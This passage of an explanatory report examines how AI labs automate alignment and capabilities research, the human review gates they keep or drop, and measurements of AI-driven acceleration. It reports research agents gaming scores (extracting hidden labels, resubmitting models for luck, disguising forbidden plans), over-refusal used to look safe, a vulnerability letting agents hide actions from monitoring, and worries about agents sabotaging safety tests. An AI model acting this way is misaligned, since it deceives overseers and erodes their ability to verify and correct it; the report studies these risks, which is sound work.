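Training resumed on 1 October, three days after OpenAI published the proposal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the restart to security repairs and to tests in which AI agents tried to break out, and doesn't mention a safety case.

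By 18 November, OpenAI had adopted at least part of the proposal. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or deployment. It acknowledged that the new requirements slowed releases, and it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But it said only that its safety advisory group "may" review its decisions, a weaker commitment than the vetoes in the September proposal.

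In September Anthropic committed to a different kind of check, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators who can only observe and report don't make research wait, so they aren't a gate. They can still reveal whether the company's own gates work, if they have enough access. METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn was originally going to check how much computing power went to safety, but this check was dropped midway. Pistillo and colleagues take this, along with the heavy redactions, as evidence that voluntary access won't be enough in the long run. As of early December, there seems to be no public sign that Anthropic has given outside evaluators the power to delay a training run.

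Outside reviewers can find vulnerabilities as well as add accountability. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found several new ones, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

### Why companies drop gates

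Pistillo and colleagues of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expect the remaining gates to disappear. They define the handoff as complete when AI agents develop their successors without humans directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising the work. On their reading, AI companies expect this in 2027 or 2028. They worry most that a company could unknowingly hand control to misaligned agents, which could then pass their aims on to the next generation and sabotage the tests meant to detect this.

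Amdahl's law explains the pressure to keep removing human gates. Suppose a project has ten gates that each took 2% of the original time, and AI makes everything else almost instant. The project can then run at most 5 times faster. Removing one gate raises that limit to only about 5.6, but when two gates remain, removing one raises it from 25 to 50. A company therefore has the strongest incentive to remove a gate when very few are left, and those may be the most important for safety.

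Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If all that waiting held up research, removing it could make the work up to five times faster. The real gain is probably smaller, because one person can run several sessions and leave some idle while attending to others.

Companies lose more by waiting when they have competitors. 80,000 Hours points out that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its rivals gain about a month. If a rival's AI could do all of its research, the rival might gain several months' worth of progress in that time. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects companies to remove people from the loop once those people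 stop contributing.

Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Adding human reviewers is harder than adding computing power. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the rest. Most flags may be harmless, but at that rate reviewing 5,000 serious ones would take 100 weeks. Reviewers could hurry in an emergency, or approve cases without properly reading them.

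### Why companies keep them

Incidents have been the main cause of new gates. Both of OpenAI's stops followed security failures, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. When an agent damages another company's systems, managers need to be able to show who approved its work and why. But attention to an incident can fade while competition continues. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports an exception, Anthropic's decision to delay the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which the company said didn't depend on any security incident.

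Law gives companies another reason to keep people involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out practices for models covered by the EU's AI Act. Still, Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI. They want a US government body to set a reporting standard that would have each company list the decisions it reserves for people. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

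Some gates come from stated policy. In September, OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Following this policy would keep people involved even if AI could do all the research. A company that follows it alone could fall behind its competitors, so it has a reason to want the same rule for everyone.

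OpenAI proposed such a rule around the start of December. Companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before their models passed agreed limits on capability. OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it couldn't know whether other labs followed comparable standards. Common limits would reduce that disadvantage, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI left open how to enforce them. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist admits that this measure is hard to compare between labs and misses some improvements in reasoning.

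## Redesigning alignment research so that fewer steps need people

A lab that removes a human check saves time but misses the problems a person would have caught. It misses fewer if it first redesigns the research so that a machine can do the check, or so that one human decision covers many results. In Amdahl's law, this redesign lowers *f*, because AI can then speed up steps that used to wait for a person. The table shows four ways to do it.

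| Redesign | What people put in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a vague aim into a score | A definition of the aim and a test that measures it | Agents can try hundreds of methods without asking anyone | The score rises but the aim gets no closer |
| Replace human checks with proofs or automated audits | A formal statement to prove, or a description of the behavior to look for | A verdict without a wait for a reviewer | The statement omits something important, or the model notices the audit |
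| Divide the problem into parts | Smaller claims that together would support the large one | Parts that machines or different people can check at the same time | Every part passes, but all of them rest on the same false assumption |
| Check the test instead of every result | Careful work on the test before the search begins | Human effort that grows slowly as results multiply | A flaw in the test affects every result |

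### A score for weak supervision

Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors used the first of these. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In place of people, a small model labels training examples for a larger one and makes some mistakes. The researchers want the larger model to learn the task without learning the mistakes.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

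PGR = (strong model's score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 70% after training on the weak model's labels and 80% after training on correct ones, the PGR is 0.5. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Both models were small enough that a training run took less than two hours.

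On this measure, the two people described in the first section scored 0.23 after a week. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.97 after 800 agent-hours over five days, at about $22 per agent-hour including computing. Each agent started with a deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods and submit as many attempts as they liked, while the people only tuned four published methods.

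Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the two best methods transferred to other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code, and the code score was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at judging code. This method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

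A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of half a point, which could easily have been noise. Anthropic says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe a different one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on the production system. Wen and colleagues also suspect that their way of drawing out the model's preferences was too simple.

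People seem to have done more in this project than propose research directions, though Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called that their only meaningful role in his newsletter Import AI (2026). Agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas, but they still scored almost three times as high as the people had. The agents couldn't have searched at all without the score, and people had built the datasets, hidden the correct labels and thrown out entries produced by cheating.

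### Ten failures with ready-made tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), privacy violations and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose three to five benchmarks and a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

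Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then searched for a fix in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores zero, lower than the 40% for a method that closes 40% of the gap on each. This discourages agents from working only on the easiest benchmark.

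According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten top-scoring methods also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over when the researchers applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each method. For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

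Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted written proposals and couldn't revise them after seeing a result. The agents also benefited from luck, since each winning score was the highest of roughly 150. If all those methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

A headline comparison from Anthropic makes the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both methods centered on training the model to answer a question under pressure as it would if asked neutrally.

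The costs differed more clearly, at about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the rental of five chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time would cost $1,200. A lab could therefore get about 150 tested methods for not much more than the cost of one untested idea from a researcher.

Human ideas didn't improve the agents' search either. Thirty runs that each started from a human proposal did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. In another test, on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), giving five agents five different human ideas made their early attempts more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

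This seems to conflict with the weak-supervisor experiment, where different starting points helped. The reason may be that these ten failures already had well-known remedies. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. All the agents had also read the human literature, so the result shows only that they didn't need a person to choose among known approaches.

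Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one, as labs may eventually want to do. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score.

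### How agents exploit a score

An agent trying to raise its score may do so in ways unrelated to the research aim. In the weak-supervisor experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

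Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the test. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Some tricks worked on test data from a different source because it contained the same accidental patterns. The researchers concluded that others should test agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

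In the later study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, though future models may not.

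Agents can also raise a score without improving safety, even when they follow every rule. When one team had a single prompt-injection benchmark to work on, its winning method closed 71% of the gap there. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2% of one gap and made the other 12% wider. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark likewise achieved almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they hadn't used.

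Refusing more requests is an especially easy way for a model to look safe. In one run, agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best version that passed all the checks scored 21.6. Another scored 48 but refused too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this and set a limit on refusals beforehand. Without that limit, they would have chosen a less helpful model and reported more than twice the score.

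The check for lost abilities was weaker. It tested general knowledge, school maths and instruction-following, but would miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points on any of them. Instruction-following got worse under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be chance, but together they probably reflect a real loss that the check missed.

### Audits and proofs in place of human checks

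An audit with new situations can reveal whether a fix works outside the benchmarks. Building one by hand means writing scenarios, simulating tools and reading long transcripts. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of this. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains the process:

1. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction". For example, it might tell the auditor to pose as a partner in a wealth management firm, and to leave a file showing that the firm will make its AI adviser push risky investments from tomorrow.
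2. An auditor model invents the details, simulates the files and tools, and talks to the model under test. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user, and cites the relevant passages.
4. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the instruction.

Anthropic's researchers once spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models depend on their written reasoning. Recreating it with Petri took about 15 minutes, although it helped that they already knew what they wanted. Petri can save even more time on reading transcripts. A pilot study produced 555 transcripts per model, and at 20 minutes per transcript, a person would need 185 hours to read those for one model.

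Chen and colleagues also used Petri to check their benchmark scores. On deception, a mid-ranked method did as well in the audit as the winner. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method achieved almost all of the winner's improvement. This is weak evidence because they audited only four methods for each failure, but it suggests that much of the later searching raised scores without making the models safer.

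The judge can also be wrong. In the pilot study, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. Anthropic recommends that people read a sample of transcripts to check the judge. It also says that models at the time were poor at inventing realistic scenarios without help.

Petri also needs upkeep, because models increasingly recognise tests. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers rewrote the seed instructions by hand and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together these changes led to a median 47% drop in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But the researchers had also made the opportunities to misbehave harder to spot, and some models that missed them scored the same as models that noticed and declined them.

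Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri's third version can test a model with the instructions and software it has in real use. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside the company will see Petri's results as neutral.

Even a second look by the same model can help. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems in its work that it hadn't mentioned but identified immediately when asked. An automated review can prompt the model for problems every time, although this won't catch errors the model can't detect.

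Formal proofs reduce human checking further. If people write a claim in a precise enough language, a program can verify every step of its proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. In the omission project, a proof could establish that the scoring program counts omissions correctly, but not that the model is candid, because nobody has a formal definition of candour for a language model. People would still have to check that the statement the AI proved is the one they care about.

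### Dividing a claim into parts

When no single test or proof covers a claim, a team can divide it. The claim that the omission fix works might become five smaller ones:

- The test prompts contain the information they are supposed to contain.
- The training code does what its description says.
- No test prompts got into the training data.
- The omission rate fell by more than chance would explain.
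- The improvement will carry over to real use.

Machines can do most of the work of checking the first four parts at the same time. If each of the five parts used to take a person two days to check, the total could fall from ten days to two, plus the time needed to decide whether the parts together support the original claim.

Bowkis and colleagues expect trouble with that last decision. Some proposals for supervising advanced AI divide hard questions into easier ones, or have AI systems debate in front of a judge. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these proposals have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason.

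The parts may also be less clear-cut than they look. An agent that searches for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does. If the same agent makes those choices for every part, checking the parts separately may not expose a bad choice. In the omission project, all the prompts might involve written hints when the model mostly omits information it got from images. The first four claims could then be true even though the fifth is false.

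### The work that stayed human

People chose the problems in both studies, and chose ones that suited automation. Anthropic says it picked weak supervision because it has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems aren't so neat. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already studied widely. A new or very rare failure has no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation will have, and building tools that turn a few examples of a failure into a test, but neither exists in a proven form.

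People also had to check that the tests worked. For each benchmark they considered, Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses to make sure that the answer key was right and that bad responses showed the failure in question rather than a misunderstanding. Ten failures with four to six benchmarks each would mean reading 2,000 to 3,000 items. At a minute per item, that would take at most 50 hours, or less than two minutes for each of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed.

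This is why checking the test can take so much less time than checking every result. If a test takes *D* hours to build and serves *N* results, and people still spend *c* hours on each result, the human time per result is

*D*/*N* + *c*

Suppose a full review takes eight hours per result, while a good test takes 100 hours to build and leaves half an hour of human work per result. Including the time to build it, the test takes about 1.2 hours per result if it is used on 150 results, but 10.5 hours if it is used on only ten, which is longer than a full review. It saves time overall only from the fourteenth result. If models learn to recognise the test or agents find a way to exploit it before then, the team will have spent more time on it than it saved.

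The human work left on each result may grow. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. But they expect the methods to become harder to verify if developers train agents only to get good scores. Chen and colleagues had their agents write a short paper on each method, partly so people could still follow the work.

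Someone also has to judge whether the score reflects the real aim, and for some safety claims no test can settle that. Even a good score can omit something that matters in practice. For example, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their fixes would survive extended further training on other tasks, as they would have to in many real products.

Anthropic hopes agents will eventually help with these judgements too. If agents found a method for learning from weak supervision that worked in many areas, labs could use it to train agents to evaluate research that has no clear score. The failed production trial suggests this is still some way off.

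Slow tests would limit the gains even if people did everything right. Each agent in the ten-failure study tried about 30 methods in at most two days. But some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each test took two days, trying 30 methods in sequence would take two months. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They propose training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that labs run only the most promising ones.

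### One project before and after

In the earlier example, the omission project took sixty working days, eighteen of them on slow steps. The table uses an invented but plausible breakdown of those days and assumes AI makes the automated steps ten times faster. In the redesigned version, the team spends twice as long on the test, adding hidden prompts, a limit on unhelpful answers and an automated audit so that agents can move between rounds without waiting for a reviewer. People also spend an extra day at the end looking for ways the winning method might have exploited the score.

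| Step | Before automation | With AI, same design | With AI, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Building and checking the test | 3 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| Coding, training and running tests | 42 days | 4.2 days | 4.2 days |
| Human review between rounds | 10 days | 10 days | 0 days |
| Judging the final result | 3 days | 3 days | 4 days |
| Total | 60 days | 22.2 days | 16.2 days |
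| Speedup | 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The redesign cuts the slow steps from eighteen days to twelve, which in effect lowers *f* from 0.3 to 0.2 and raises the ceiling on the speedup from 3.3 to 5. Before the redesign, review between rounds was the longest step once AI had sped up the rest. Building the test is now the longest step, and faster agents wouldn't shorten it.

The time saved depends on how good the test is. If the final inspection finds that the winning method exploited a flaw in the test, the team spends three days repairing the test, then repeats the search and inspects the new winner. The project then takes about 27 days, five more than if the team had kept the human reviews. But if the inspection finds no flaw and a second project can use the test unchanged, the second project takes only about ten days.

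## What has been measured inside AI companies

The days in that example are invented, and real measurements from inside AI companies are much coarser. The most thorough so far concerns capabilities. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held around fifteen interviews. They also studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, but didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

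Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could publish its main conclusions, but the redactions removed most of its best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might not have reached the same conclusions from it.

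### How much faster the models are improving

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

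News reports give different ranges for the speedup because METR published several, and they describe different things.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval around the 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates from the same kind of data under other analysis choices |
| 1.4 | The estimate when the analysis includes other developers' models |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that wouldn't surprise METR, given everything it saw |

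The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the benchmark result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that part of the rise in scores may be a one-off jump, because Anthropic trained Mythos in a much larger run than its earlier models and such a run usually brings one. For example, if scores used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, but 5 of those points came from the jump, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord also estimates a factor of 1.4 from the real scores, according to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours.

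A one-off jump is less likely to be the whole explanation, because three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 stayed on the steeper trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that these models also explain why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Rodriguez adds that Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

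The 1.4 figure from the comparison with other developers is harder to dismiss. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or tuning its models less closely to benchmarks than they were. If it was catching up, some of its extra speed might not last. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

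The index could also understate progress. Rodriguez notes that maths scores have barely accelerated, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems. Once models have nearly mastered a benchmark, their scores can't rise much further, and this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure.

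The public evidence for this figure is fairly limited. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own, but METR thinks other factors probably played a large role at that point, so the timing is only weak evidence that AI caused it.

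METR also looked for bottlenecks, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes its finding. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

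Many steps could be slow and that finding would still hold. A company whose unautomated steps cap it at five times its old pace can go from two to three times that pace without those steps looking like an obstacle. The four limits METR names also don't include the time people take to check results or decide what to do next.

### A threshold at twice the old speed

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, or the company expects it to be, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place by the time this threshold is met.

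In August 2026 Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had less confidence in this judgement than before, because models were starting to reach the top scores on its most concrete tests. Brinsa adds that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

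In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

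The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. A company could truthfully report "less than 2" or "about 2" from the same data, but only "about 2" sounds like a reason to act. A rule that took effect when the top of the estimate's range passed 2 would depend less on the company's wording.

Anthropic's statements have since moved closer to METR's. Cotra quotes a stock-market filing from early November in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing the company said it had crossed the threshold, based on current progress and on what it expects from its next models. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stands relative to the policy.

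### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling labour

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of capabilities progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that.

1. Capabilities improve through larger training runs and through better software. Training compute didn't grow any faster than before, so all the acceleration has to come from software. If software used to provide two-thirds of progress, it must now improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If it provided half, it must improve 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.
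2. Better software takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour. Researchers then need an uplift of between 4 and 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift is about 10.

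The effect of ideas becoming harder to find can be large. Suppose a lab used to need 50% more labour each year to maintain its pace, and met that need by hiring. If it now uses up ideas twice as fast, it needs 2.25 times as much labour after a year to maintain its new pace. Hiring still supplies only a factor of 1.5, so AI's contribution has to grow by another factor of 1.5, for example from an uplift of 6 at the start of the year to 9 by the end.

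Cotra means serial uplift, and she doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

Her estimate depends heavily on how much faster progress has become. The table applies the first two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming that software used to provide two-thirds of progress.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
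| 1.3 times as fast | 1.45 times | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |

Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from the eightfold rise in merged code, which would fit progress at 1.4 times the old pace. His data came from the second quarter of 2026, before Anthropic had trained its strongest internal models, so he and Cotra could both be right about different months. But if Ord's reading of the scores is right, there is little reason to believe in a tenfold uplift.

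Cotra notes that her 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 or so that Anthropic's staff gave in October for their own productivity. The agreement is only modest support, because plausible changes to her assumptions could put her figure anywhere from about 2 to well above 10, and the 12 comes from very informal polls.

### Fitting Amdahl's law to 12 and 2

Someone could also put the 12 and the doubling of progress straight into Amdahl's law. If the automated steps run 12 times faster and the whole process runs twice as fast, then

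2 = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/12)

This gives an *f* of 5/11, or about 0.45, and a maximum speedup of 2.2x. On this reading, Anthropic has already gained almost all it can from faster tools.

Cotra's model fits roughly the same two numbers without any slow human steps, so they don't show that people still do 45% of the old work at the old speed. In the model, the whole shortfall comes from computing power and from ideas getting harder to find. If every researcher does everything 12 times faster and computing power grows as before, software progress speeds up by the square root of 12, or about 3.5. Overall progress then runs about 2.6 times as fast, and harder ideas would pull that down towards 2.

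Harder ideas also mean that the 2 isn't really a value of *S*, which compares the times needed for the same piece of research. If this year's improvements took more research than last year's, research sped up by more than the benchmark trend did. The number of benchmark points gained from a given amount of research may also have changed.

The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. If staff are really 4 times as productive, *f* is 0.33. If they are 12 times as productive, *f* is 0.75 when progress is 1.3 times as fast and 0.27 when it is 3 times as fast.

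The two explanations predict different things for 2027. If *f* stays at 0.45, progress can't exceed about 2.2 times the old rate, however good AI becomes. In Cotra's model, progress can keep accelerating as AI improves. Progress at three times the old rate would rule out a fixed *f* of 0.45, although the speedup might have come from AI taking over some of the slow steps.

### Asking people how much faster they are

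The figure of 12 comes from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. The Indian Express reports that it was double the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace. Staff may also have counted low-value "Cadillac tasks" in full.

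Earlier surveys at Anthropic had similar problems. METR (2026) said that a staff survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. When Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the gain was a fourfold serial uplift.

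Outside experts aren't necessarily better judges. METR also collected predictions before its 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down while they believed it had helped. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The experts, like the developers, got the direction of the effect wrong, though the slowdown itself is out of date because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's.

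METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the popularity of those tools made the results unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how 57 developers submitted tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Many other developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They were probably the people it helped most, so their absence would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. And when a developer ran several agents at once, nobody could tell how long each task had taken.

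A newer design avoids some of these problems by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

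Because the task was fixed, nobody could inflate the result by doing extra work of little value. But the 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. It also counts only the hours a person worked. A team that waited a week for each run could show the same gain and finish hardly any sooner. METR describes the study as a pilot. The task also has a clear score, which most research questions lack.

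### How much work the models do themselves

Instead of asking about productivity, companies can count how much of the work AI does. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

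The share of research work that Claude leads is a poor guide to the speedup. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now took none, and nothing else had changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. For research to be twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from help with the other 74%. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Todd's extrapolation also assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than those Claude already leads.

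Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. The resulting delays could vary widely. Someone already watching might answer an agent's question in a minute, but the same question at midnight could leave the agent idle until morning. So to estimate *f*, a company would have to record how long its agents waited.

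Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from real work at OpenAI and Google contradict the more dramatic forecasts. Between June and October 2026, the length of the internal research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart had predicted. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a machine can grade.

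Naam's evidence doesn't refute METR's estimate, since it comes from other companies and measures something else. Staff may also give better models messier tasks, which would make the trend look flatter than it is. But METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and Naam gives a good reason to expect slower gains on less well-specified ones. He also points out that Anthropic hasn't released real-work data as detailed as OpenAI's.

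### The missing measurement for safety research

None of these figures measures safety research separately. The AECI measures capabilities, and the published average of 12 isn't broken down by team. The planned check on how Anthropic divides its computing power, which the company dropped midway, would have shown how much went to safety research but not how fast that research progressed.

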